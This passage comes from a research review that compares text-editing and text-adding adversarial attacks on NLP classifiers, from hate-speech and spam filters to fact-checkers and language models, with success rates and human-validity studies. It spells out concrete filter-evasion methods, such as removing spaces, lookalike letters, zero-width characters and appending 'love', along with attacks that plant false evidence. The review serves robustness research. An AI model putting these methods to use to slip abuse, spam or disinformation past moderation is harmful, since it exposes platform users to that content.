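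Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. In one text, TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling", "romantic" with "sappy" and "ride" with "motorbike". According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Jin and colleagues had reported a score of 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews, but they had asked whether the two texts were similar, not whether the meaning was preserved. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

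"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. It raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between each original word and its replacement and to 0.98 between the original and edited texts, and it added a grammar checker. The similarity thresholds were chosen using human ratings. With these changes, the average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate fell sharply.

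| Dataset | Success with original filters | Success with stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The filter on word similarity mattered most. Without it, the success rate returned to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points. A more thorough search didn't help much either. On MR, the genetic search succeeded 12.0% of the time under the strict filters and used about 4,400 queries per text, compared with TextFooler's 27.

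These results show that TextFooler depended on loose synonyms, but they don't show that all the lost attacks were unfair. A threshold strict enough to remove bad synonyms will also remove some good ones. An edit can also change the meaning slightly while leaving the true label the same, for example by calling a dull film "tedious" instead of "disappointing".

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured directly how people label altered text. They showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. The altered reviews had all fooled a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Readers gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews. Because readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals, the edits probably account for only about 17 points of the 28% error rate on altered reviews, though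 the paper describes the full 28% as texts that people would put in a different class.

The attacks varied widely around this average. Reviews edited by TextFooler got the correct label 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly below the rate for the originals. For BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, little better than guessing. Both use a language model to propose words that fit a gap in the sentence, and "dull" fits the gap in "The film was ___" just as well as "great" does. This probably explains much of their low rate, although some attacks that use synonym lists instead also did poorly.

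In sentiment tasks, most of TextFooler's reported successes seem to keep the true label, while many of BAE's do not. Edits change the true label more easily in tasks that depend on exact wording, as the "kid" and "girl" example shows. The one-word attacks of Xu and colleagues usually kept the original label, which also suggests that careful edits can be valid.

### Whether readers notice

Readers may suspect something is wrong with a text even when they understand it. In a test by Morris and colleagues, judges distinguished film reviews edited by TextFooler from originals with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the stricter filters, their accuracy fell to 58.8%. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people suspected a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited reviews and 21.4% of the originals.

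Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, got a much milder result by asking for a rating instead of a yes-or-no answer. On the scale, 1 means the rater is "very confident" that a person wrote the text and that it was not altered, and 5 means the rater is "very confident" that a computer altered it. The table compares their results for film reviews with those of Dyrmishi and colleagues.

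| Text | Correct label (Dyrmishi) | Suspected (Dyrmishi) | Mean suspicion, 1–5 (Tonni) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | 2.05 |
| Genetic search (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.24 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.68 |
| Character edits | – | – | 2.55 |

Readers rated only 27% of the altered texts as probably or certainly altered, along with 17% of the originals. Tonni and colleagues point out that counting every score above 1 as suspicion raises the figure for altered texts to 71%, closer to the 60.3% of the earlier study, but the same rule raises the figure for originals to 61%. The two studies still differ, because the gap between altered and original texts is about 10 points under either rule, compared with 39 in the earlier study.

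Part of the difference could come from how the researchers chose the texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their sample evenly over different amounts of editing, up to 40% of the words, and found that suspicion grew with the number of changes, so the heavily edited texts would have raised their average. Tonni and colleagues used the same set of reviews for every attack and did not balance the amount of editing. Their readers often disagreed with one another, which makes the ratings noisy.

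To make an attack's edits less conspicuous, Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict how suspicious a text looks and used it as an extra filter in TextFooler. They then showed people the filtered and unfiltered versions of 23 particularly suspicious texts and asked which looked more human. Most judges chose the filtered version for 18 of the texts. The sample is small, but it suggests that attackers can avoid some of the awkwardness in edited text.

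Software may detect edits that people miss. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models rewrote true and false statements to fool a classifier. After training on 802 original and modified statements, two simple classifiers could tell which of another 200 had been modified, with accuracy well above chance.

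### How much a real attacker has to preserve

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reply that much of this criticism applies the wrong standard. Someone posting abuse only has to get past the filter and be understood, so it doesn't matter if readers notice the edits. Chen and colleagues also argue that a real attacker usually sees only whether a post gets through, has few attempts, and knows nothing about language technology.

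They tested existing attacks under these conditions on BERT classifiers trained on ten datasets for security tasks such as detecting spam, toxic posts and misinformation. TextFooler's success rate was between 0.1% and 23.9%, far below its results on reviews. One likely reason is that TextFooler can't rank most words by importance without confidence scores, because deleting a single word rarely changes the label.

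Chen and colleagues also built ROCKET, which imitates the tricks of ordinary users. It inserts spaces or symbols into words, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and adds a few harmless words such as "peace". Because ROCKET combines both kinds of attack, its success doesn't show how well edits work alone. The table compares it with the other methods on HSOL, a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets. The last column gives the average human rating, out of 2, of how well the altered toxic texts kept their harmful meaning.

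| Attack | Type of change | Success | Queries | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| SememePSO | Words | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug, light | Characters | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, heavy | Characters | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | Characters and added words | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

The argument justifies strange-looking edits only if they preserve the message. BERT-Attack and SememePSO got many tweets past the classifier, but people often no longer recognised the harmful meaning. The light version of DeepWordBug had about the same success rate as BERT-Attack, kept much more of the meaning and used far fewer queries. A misspelling is therefore more useful to someone posting abuse than a synonym that loses the meaning.

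The argument is less persuasive for spam, although a spammer can tolerate some loss of nuance. The highest success rate on two collections of emails was 6.5%, achieved by ROCKET. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that an email meant to deceive its reader still has to look natural, because awkward wording can reveal that it is phishing. They agree that the standard should depend on the attacker's purpose.

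### Character edits and tokenization

The effect of a character edit depends largely on tokenization, the step that splits a text into the units a model processes. A classifier with a fixed list of whole words has no entry for a misspelling such as "terr1ble", so it loses the evidence that "terrible" would have provided. Most newer models use pieces of words and might split the misspelling into "terr", "1" and "ble". These pieces carry less information than the original word but can still be recognisable if similar spellings appeared in training.

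Adding or removing spaces can do more damage because it changes where words begin and end. A space inside "foolish" produces "foo" and "lish", neither of which is an insult. Removing every space turns the post into a single string, which a classifier based on whole words can't recognise. A model that reads pieces of words may recover some of the original words, but the pieces won't always match them.

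Some edits are invisible on the screen. A zero-width space takes up no room, so a word containing one looks normal but no longer matches the word in the classifier's vocabulary. Similarly, the Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has a different character code.

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, compared these edits on a dataset of 20,705 tweets, most of them hateful. They attacked Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, and HateSonar, a simpler open-source classifier. They found the most toxic words by deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in Perspective's score, much as TextFooler does. The table shows the percentage of tweets that moved out of the "toxic" category. The middle column also counts tweets for which Perspective returned no score.

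| Edit | Perspective, scored tweets | Perspective, including unscored | HateSonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped in up to two words | 31.2% | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Zero-width spaces in one word | 46.9% | 48.9% | 40.6% |
| Lookalike letters in three words | 57.2% | 73.2% | 47.7% |
| Underscores in place of spaces | 78.5% | 78.5% | 67.2% |
| All spaces removed | 79.8% | 83.4% | 48.3% |
| Underscores and lookalike letters | 79.8% | 86.8% | 68.2% |

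Kahu and Ahuja report a success rate of 86.8%, but about seven percentage points of that come from tweets that Perspective didn't score because it didn't support the language it detected. Whether these count as evasions depends on what a platform does with unscored posts. The threshold also favoured the attack, because any tweet that scored below 0.66 counted as a success. Kahu and Ahuja classed scores from 0.33 to 0.66 as "maybe toxic", and a cautious moderator might still review tweets in that range.

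Spacing edits probably worked better than typos because they affected every word rather than one or two. Kahu and Ahuja suggest that the classifiers split text only at spaces and so treated the whole tweet as one word. Splitting at underscores as well would undo the edit that replaces spaces with underscores. The 2018 hate speech study *All You Need is "Love"* had already found typos and spacing changes effective.

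Kahu and Ahuja's paper appeared in 2025, but it describes a class project whose references stop in 2019, so it is weak evidence about current filters. They also found that Perspective again gave high toxicity scores to misspellings that had fooled it in 2017. They checked informally whether the edits preserved the tweets' meaning by showing some of the edited tweets to their classmates, who all agreed that the hateful meaning remained.

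*Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvChar, a more recent attack that needs much smaller changes. It targets classifiers paired with an explanation tool that highlights the words behind each decision. AdvChar uses those highlights to choose which words to edit, then replaces characters with similar-looking ones. It also tries to keep the highlights much the same, so that someone checking the explanation sees nothing unusual.

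AdvChar changed an average of about two characters per text. With the best combination of model and explanation tool for each dataset, its success rate was 79% on AG News and on SST-2, a sentiment dataset, and 80% on questions from Yahoo! Answers. The AG News result came from attacking CANINE, a model that reads individual characters and has no word list that a misspelling could be missing from. Tokenization therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness.

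Simple edits can also fail. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT to detect spam text messages, reaching 98.75% accuracy. They then changed "network customer" to "netw0rk cust0mer", added spaces, and lastly appended a phrase such as "Thanks for your time." In most of the examples shown, the spam probability moved only modestly, and no message changed from spam to legitimate. But they tested only a few messages, and they chose the edits in advance instead of searching for more effective ones. The results show that the classifier could withstand a casual attempt, but they are little evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

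### Current language models and the effect of size

Language models used as classifiers remain vulnerable to edited text, although much of the direct evidence comes from models that are now old. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used one language model to rewrite a text and another to check that the meaning stayed similar, then tested the results on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024. The attack often succeeded on its first attempt. A rival attack that inserted instructions had little effect on GPT-4o, so a model can resist inserted instructions and still be vulnerable to rewording. The paper concludes that success depends heavily on how well the attacker's model writes, which suggests that better language models could produce better attacks. *SEP-Attack* also reports higher success than rival methods on Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5.

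Larger models seem to handle spelling changes better, though the clearest comparison uses school maths problems rather than classification. *FLUKE* (2025) made small changes to these problems and measured how often the changes caused failures in three sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Change | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capital letters | 11% | 2% | 5% |
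| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |

Almost all the improvement came between the smallest model and the middle one, and the largest did no better. Negation remained difficult at every size. An attacker who has to preserve the true label can't just insert "not", but could use negation to reword a sentence, such as by changing "rude" to "far from polite".

Heavy misspelling still causes serious errors. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested Qwen3-30B on maths problems without its step-by-step reasoning mode. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 48.2% at a typo setting of 30, and to 1.1% at a setting of 100. Shuffling letters did less harm, with accuracy falling to 71.6% at a setting of 30. Maths is probably a harsher test than classification, because misreading one quantity can ruin an answer, while a hateful post often contains several clues to its meaning.

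## Experiments that run both attacks on the same classifiers

Success rates for concatenation attacks and manipulation attacks are hard to compare across papers, because the papers usually test different classifiers on different texts. Several studies run both kinds of attack on the same classifiers. Those comparisons are fair only if both attacks can change a similar amount of text and search equally thoroughly for the best change, and most don't meet both conditions. T3's comparison doesn't count, because it let TextFooler change only the added sentence.

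### Hate speech classifiers that read words or characters

For *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier papers. Two of them look at strings of up to five characters and learned from comments on Wikipedia. The other five look at whole words and learned from tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues tried four edits and two additions on each:

- Typos: swap two letters inside a word, leaving the first and last letters in place.
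- Digits: replace letters with numbers that look like them.
- Split words: put a space inside each content word.
- Joined words: remove every space.
- Common words: append 10 to 50 common English words.
- Harmless words: append 10 to 50 words that are common in the non-hateful training texts.

They altered only the hateful texts, and no attack queried the classifier. The table gives the F1 for the "hate" label, where zero means that the classifier caught no hateful text.

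| Classifier and training texts | No attack | Typos | Digits | Split | Joined | Common words | Harmless words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Simple neural network, characters (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression, words (tweets, three labels) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
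| CNN+GRU network, words (same tweets, two labels) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CNN+GRU network, words (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CNN+GRU network, words (tweets on refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM, words (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

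For the two logistic regression models, the simplest in the study, the more damaging attack depended on whether the model used characters or words. Replacing letters with digits cut the character model's F1 from 0.75 to 0.61 and the word model's from 0.50 to 0.04. Adding harmless words cut them to 0.47 and 0.45 respectively. A word model can't match "stup1d" to "stupid", but a character model can still use the letters "stup". The same pattern holds across the study for the strongest attack of each kind. Joining the words left every word model with an F1 of 0.01 or less, while adding harmless words did the most damage to both character models.

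It is less clear that taking words as input protects a classifier against additions. Only one word model resisted them well, and Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to its training data. That model chooses between "hate", "offensive" and "neither", and about three quarters of its training tweets were offensive but not hateful. A hateful post would therefore escape mostly by being classified as offensive, and adding ordinary words seldom makes a post look offensive. Adding common words hurt the same CNN+GRU design far more when it was trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims than when it was trained on racist and sexist tweets. The paper concludes that additions affect character and word models comparably, but the word models' losses ranged from a tenth of their F1 to nearly all of it.

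The attacks also changed the text by different amounts. Swapping letters for digits or removing spaces alters the whole post, while the concatenation attacks added about 30 words on average. That more than doubles a typical 20-word tweet, but the median Wikipedia comment has 42 words. The character models therefore received a proportionally smaller addition, yet still lost over a third of their F1. No one tested whether people could read the altered posts. Gröndahl and colleagues relied on earlier research into how people read jumbled letters and digits, and they accept that a post without spaces takes some effort to read.

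They then retrained each model on its original data plus a copy altered by the attack it would be tested on. This worked well against most edits and additions. The LSTM's score recovered from 0.19 to 0.71 against the digit attack and from 0.15 to 0.69 against added harmless words. Retraining did not help word models when the words were joined, because each joined post is a new "word" that never appeared in training. The character models recovered completely from that attack. Retraining also made the three-label model worse against harmless words, reducing its F1 from 0.45 to 0.30.

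### Joined words plus "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues also combined the two types of attack by removing every space from a hateful post and appending the word "love". The scores of all five word models fell to 0.01 or less, and those of the two character models fell to 0.52 and 0.55.

Despite the paper's title, adding "love" seems to have contributed little on these seven models. Joining the words had already reduced the word models' scores to almost zero and the character models' scores to 0.54 and 0.56. The extra word is better understood as a safeguard in case another word model classifies the joined string as hateful, since a familiar, friendly word gives that model another word to base its classification on.

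The combined attack also worked on Google's Perspective. Nine insulting sentences scored between 0.88 and 0.99 before the attack and between 0.15 and 0.37 after it. Perspective treated anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic. The same sentences with typos and spacing changes from a 2017 attack still scored between 0.38 and 0.94. The sample is small, and Gröndahl and colleagues did not report how much each half of the attack would lower the scores on its own. Kahu and Ahuja later succeeded against Perspective by removing spaces alone, which suggests that joining the words caused most of the drop here too.

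Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding hateful words to an ordinary post makes it hateful, but adding harmless words to a hateful post need not make it harmless. A standard classifier treats the two labels symmetrically, and they argue that enough added material could in principle push any such classifier towards a chosen label. Their proposed remedies include going back to keyword lists, which ignore everything except hateful terms.

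The diagnosis is convincing for hate speech, but keyword lists would be a poor solution on their own. They depend on exact spellings, so an attacker who can no longer append words can go back to using digits and typos. They would also flag harmless swearing, as Perspective did in the paper when adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its score from 0.02 to 0.77.

### A tautology against a misspelling

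Inference allows a stricter check on whether added text leaves the label alone. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, appended tautologies to pairs from MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. If $h$ is the hypothesis and $\top$ is a tautology, then

$$h \land \top \equiv h$$

Adding "and true is true" to a hypothesis does not change the situations in which it is true, so its relation to the premise stays the same. If a premise entails "The country's history has been turbulent", it also entails "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". The result sounds strange, but people's labels still matched the original ones for 91% of the pairs with this ending, and for 85% when the phrase appeared five times after the premise.

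Naik and colleagues compared three additions with one edit. They put "and true is true" or "and false is not true" after the hypothesis, or repeated "and true is true" five times after the premise. For the edit, they misspelled one random word of the hypothesis by swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the same tests on the stronger language models BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy on pairs from the same kinds of writing as the training data. Guessing would score about 33%.

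| Model | No change | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | Five repeats after premise | One misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| Stacked BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
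| Bag of word vectors | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 85.3% |

Adding either ending to the hypothesis lowered all nine models' accuracy more than the misspelling did. The plain BiLSTM, for example, fell from 70.2% to 51.4% with the negated tautology and to 65.0% with the misspelling. On average, the six older models lost 23 points with the negated tautology and 9 with the misspelling, while the three newer ones lost 30 and 6. The newer models were still more accurate under every attack. Their average lead shrank from 18 points to about 12 when the tautology followed the hypothesis, but grew to 33 when the repeats followed the premise, which barely affected the newer models.

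Most of the new errors were predictions of "neutral". Naik and colleagues had expected "not" to make the models predict contradiction, since negative words often accompany contradictions in the training data. The older models also wrongly predicted "neutral" after "and true is true", which contains no negation. On that test, the share of the BiLSTM's errors that were false predictions of "neutral" rose from 38.5% to 83.2%. Naik and colleagues concluded that the models treat shared words as a sign of entailment, and the added words have no match in the premise.

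The newer models fit this explanation less well. BERT and XLNet mostly turned entailments into "neutral", as the older models did, but RoBERTa mostly turned neutral pairs into entailments. Aspillaga and colleagues also repeated "and true is true" up to five times after the hypothesis. XLNet lost about 20 points with one copy, then recovered almost all of them as more were added. If the damage came from lost overlap or from diluting the original words, more copies should have made it worse.

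Dilution may explain part of the result for misspellings. RiverCorners, the BiLSTM and the bag of word vectors all average or add their word vectors, and each lost only three to five points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a single damaged word has little effect on the total. As in the averaging model of hate speech, dilution protects a classifier against one edit but does not stop an attacker from adding more words.

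The table can't show that additions are stronger in general, because the two attacks change very different amounts of text. One adds four or five words to a single sentence, and the other changes a letter or two in a word that may not matter to the classifier. Better-chosen edits do much more damage, as TextFooler's results against BERT on SNLI showed.

Naik and colleagues also retrained two of the models on pairs ending in "and false is not true". The BiLSTM recovered to 68.9% on that phrase but scored 49.0% when the ending was "green is not red". The stacked BiLSTM did not recover even on the phrase it had trained on.

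### When the edits reach every word

Aspillaga and colleagues also tested question answering, with a much larger budget for the edits. They compared Jia and Liang's distractors, which add one sentence to a paragraph, with errors in every one of its words. They left the question unchanged and adjusted the expected answer to match the new spelling. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

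| Change to the paragraph | Match-LSTM | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| One distractor (ADDONESENT) | 30.0 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| Worst of several distractors (ADDSENT) | 24.8 | 55.9 | 61.6 | 61.5 |
| People's real typing errors in every word | 19.7 | 47.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped in every word | 17.8 | 33.8 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
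| One letter replaced in every word | 9.4 | 23.1 | 27.2 | 30.4 |

Here the edits did more damage on all four models. The change of task may account for some of this, since a system that has to find an exact stretch of text does worse when nothing in the paragraph matches the question. The larger number of edits is the more obvious reason. Corrupting one letter in a hypothesis lowered RoBERTa's score by about five points, while corrupting one in every word of a paragraph lowered it by 55.

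Even with equal coverage, the number of changes is a poor guide to their effect. On every model, replacing a letter with its keyboard neighbour did more damage than swapping two letters. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that swaps may be more common in the models' training text, or that swapped words may stay closer to the originals after tokenization. They also warn that real text rarely contains errors at this rate, so these figures, which describe severe stress, are a poor estimate of ordinary performance.

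### Replacing evidence or adding to it

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It attacks fact-verification systems that check claims against Wikipedia. Such a system searches for the sentences most relevant to a claim, keeps the top five, and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or give too little information. The experiment uses FEVER, a dataset of about 185,000 claims written for fact verification.

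Abdelnabi and Fritz created altered versions of the relevant sentences. In one run they replaced the originals with these versions, and in the other they added them to the collection and kept the originals. The two runs used the same altered wording and differed only in whether the original sentences remained. The researchers changed or added at most five sentences per claim. Before the attack, the system correctly classified 89.0% of supported claims and 71.2% of refuted ones.

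| Altered sentence | Supported claims, original replaced | Supported claims, original kept | Refuted claims, original replaced | Refuted claims, original kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes a reader can't see | 39.7% | 88.3% | 50.3% | 70.6% |
| Important words replaced | 50.7% | 88.8% | 59.8% | 70.3% |
| Paraphrase chosen to leave out the key fact | 51.0% | 88.8% | 54.3% | 71.0% |
| Rewritten to support the false claim | – | – | 49.2% | 51.2% |

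The attacks in the top three rows try to hide evidence, and they worked only when the attacker could replace the original sentence. If that sentence stayed in the collection, the system found it and answered almost as accurately as before. The attack in the bottom row tries to plant false evidence, and it worked nearly as well when the original stayed, with accuracy on refuted claims only two points higher. With these methods, someone who can publish a new page but not edit an existing one can therefore plant evidence but not hide it. Abdelnabi and Fritz caution that a future attack might hide evidence by adding sentences that outrank it in the search.

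The planted sentences exploited a weakness that is almost the reverse of the one in hate speech detection. The hate speech classifiers based their label on the whole text, when one hateful part should have been enough. The fact-checking system seems to have relied on any sentence that agreed with the claim, without weighing it against sentences that disagreed. Abdelnabi and Fritz found this when they tried to make true claims look false, which was much harder than making false claims look true. They wrote counterclaims for 150 supported claims and generated evidence for the counterclaims. The attack had limited success, and the system often still labelled a claim "supported" when most of the sentences it had retrieved contradicted it.

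Not every drop in the table is strictly an error. If a paraphrase has removed the key fact, "not enough information" may be the right answer for a system given only the remaining text. Abdelnabi and Fritz deliberately allow this because real disinformation does not have to preserve the facts. The invisible character changes are the fairest test of an edit, since a human reader still sees the original sentence. They were also the most damaging edits in the table, cutting accuracy on supported claims by almost 50 points.

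*Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) compares putting false evidence in a new document with putting it in an existing one. It calls the first attack "adversarial addition" and the second "adversarial modification", but the modification consists of appending a sentence to an existing article. Both attacks therefore add text, so the experiment does not compare concatenation with manipulation.

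Du and colleagues tested an addition attack and a modification attack on claims that the original evidence refuted or left undecided. The addition attack used GROVER, a language model that writes news-style articles, to produce ten articles for each claim. The modification attack appended paraphrases of the claim to relevant articles.

| Text added | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 70.8% | 75.9% |
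| New generated articles | 28.6% | 29.0% | 51.9% |
| New articles, one sentence retrieved | 34.8% | 34.1% | 60.9% |
| Paraphrased claim in an existing article | 32.6% | 37.2% | 52.7% |
| Distractor in an existing article | 53.8% | 42.8% | 60.9% |

New articles did slightly more damage than added sentences, but they also contained far more text. When the system could retrieve only one sentence from them, neither location had a consistent advantage. The attacker's wording mattered more than the location. News articles that Du and colleagues collected from the web, on the same topics as the claims, reduced the accuracy of CorefBERT and KGAT by only about three points. The generated articles addressed each claim directly, and GROVER copied about a fifth of the claims.

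The last row is the fairest test of the true label, because the added sentence was about something else and supported nothing. Following Jia and Liang, Du and colleagues created it by changing names, numbers and key words in the claim. The attack did the most damage on undecided claims, where the collection contained nothing to contradict the added sentence. KGAT's accuracy dropped from 69.0% to 16.7% on these claims, but only from 72.5% to 68.9% on refuted claims. MLA became slightly more accurate on refuted claims.

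### Two benchmarks that disagree

Two larger collections of attacks rank the families in opposite orders, although they use many of the same methods. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a test set from 14 attacks on sentiment, inference and the detection of duplicate questions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, attacked the instructions given to language models. For *PromptRobust*, the table gives the average relative loss, which is

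$$1 - \frac{\text{performance after the attack}}{\text{performance before the attack}}$$

For *Adversarial GLUE*, the table gives the accuracy on attacked texts, averaged here over the six language models that were not specially trained to resist attacks. A stronger attack therefore has a lower number in the middle column and a higher number in the last column.

| Attack | *Adversarial GLUE*, accuracy | *PromptRobust*, relative loss |
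|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 56% | 31% |
| BERT-Attack (words that fit the context) | 60% | 33% |
| TextBugger (typos) | 57% | 21% |
| Added tautologies or random strings | 40% | 11–12% |

In *Adversarial GLUE*, additions were harder than any kind of word edit for all ten models tested, including four with special training. But the edits had to pass several filters, from which Wang and colleagues exempted the added tautologies and web links because these are valid by definition. An edited text stayed in the set only if it fooled two further models, changed at most 15% of the words, and kept its original label according to at least four of five annotators. The filters cut TextFooler's success rate on film reviews from 95.4% to 9.0%.

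It isn't clear which family this favours. Removing edits that changed the true label makes the remaining edits easier for a good classifier, but keeping only those that fool several models makes them harder. The additions were probably selected too, since BERT got only 24% of them right, which is worse than guessing on any of the tasks. When Aspillaga and colleagues appended the same tautologies to every hypothesis, BERT got 57% to 61% right. The *Adversarial GLUE* set therefore seems to consist largely of additions that had already fooled a model.

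The paper's abstract says that about 90% of the attacks changed the meaning or misled human readers, but its own breakdown doesn't show that nine out of ten edits are invalid. Automatic filters removed around 60–80% of all the generated examples for changing too many words or failing to transfer. Of the edited texts that reached the annotators, between about half and 70% failed, either because people disagreed about the label or because they agreed on a different one. That failure rate is still a serious problem, and it is in line with the criticisms of TextFooler.

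*PromptRobust* instead attacks the instruction, such as a request to classify a review as positive or negative, and leaves the review itself unchanged. An outsider who controls only the text to be classified could not make these changes. Zhu and colleagues say their main aim is to imitate mistakes that users and developers make when writing instructions. One altered instruction affects every text that follows it, so these edits are more like a universal attack than ordinary word substitution.

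The edits also had more options to choose from, since TextFooler and BERT-Attack could try many words in many positions, while the additions came from three fixed tautologies and 50 random strings. The averages combine models with very different results. Across all attacks, Vicuna lost 69% of its performance and Llama 2 lost 51%, while UL2 and GPT-4 lost 8% each. GPT-4's figure comes from instructions written to fool ChatGPT, so it may understate what a direct attack could do. *PromptRobust* is therefore good evidence that badly worded instructions can lower some models' performance, but weak evidence about which attack on the classified text works better.

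### The results across tasks

| Study | Task | Added text | Edits | More damaging | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All You Need is "Love"*, character models | Hate speech | 10–50 words | Typos, digits, spacing | Added text | Unequal amounts, no search by either |
| *All You Need is "Love"*, word models | Hate speech | 10–50 words | Typos, digits, spacing | Edits | Unequal amounts, no search by either |
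| Naik and colleagues | Inference | 4–5 words after the hypothesis | One misspelled word | Added text | Much larger budget for additions |
| Aspillaga and colleagues | Inference | 4–5 words after the hypothesis | One misspelled word | Added text | Much larger budget for additions |
| Aspillaga and colleagues | Question answering | One sentence | Errors in every word | Edits | Much larger budget for edits |
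| Abdelnabi and Fritz, hiding evidence | Fact verification | Altered sentence beside the original | Altered sentence in place of the original | Edits | Same altered sentences |
| Abdelnabi and Fritz, planting evidence | Fact verification | Altered sentence beside the original | Altered sentence in place of the original | Nearly equal | Same altered sentences |
| *Adversarial GLUE* | Sentiment and inference | Tautologies, links | Synonyms, typos | Added text | Stricter filters for edits |
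| *PromptRobust* | Several, through the instruction | Tautologies, random strings | Synonyms, typos | Edits | More search for edits |

The table shows that neither family of attacks is always stronger. It also gives a reason to distrust rankings from a single study. In both sets of experiments where one attack had a much larger budget, that attack did more damage. Aspillaga and colleagues also got opposite rankings from the same three language models when they changed the task and the budget.

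The attacker's goal is a better guide to how well an attack will work than the attack's name. An edit can remove evidence the classifier relies on, while the fact-verification results show that an addition may be useless for this if the original evidence remains in the input. If the attacker needs to supply a reason for the wrong answer, an addition can work almost as well as an edit. The hate speech results complicate this, because when a classifier weighs all the text together, evidence that is still present can have too little effect on its answer.

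The comparisons provide less evidence about the size of the difference, and very little about current systems. The newest model they include is GPT-4, from 2023, and it was tested only with attacks designed for another model. In the slightly later GPT-4o results in *From Insight to Exploit*, rewording worked better than inserted instructions, but inserted instructions are only one kind of addition. Jev also resisted inserted instructions, yet suffixes found by search still worked against it. A convincing ranking for today's models would need an experiment that allows edits and additions the same number of queries on the same texts, and has people check the true label after both.

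## Whether a defence against one attack works against the other

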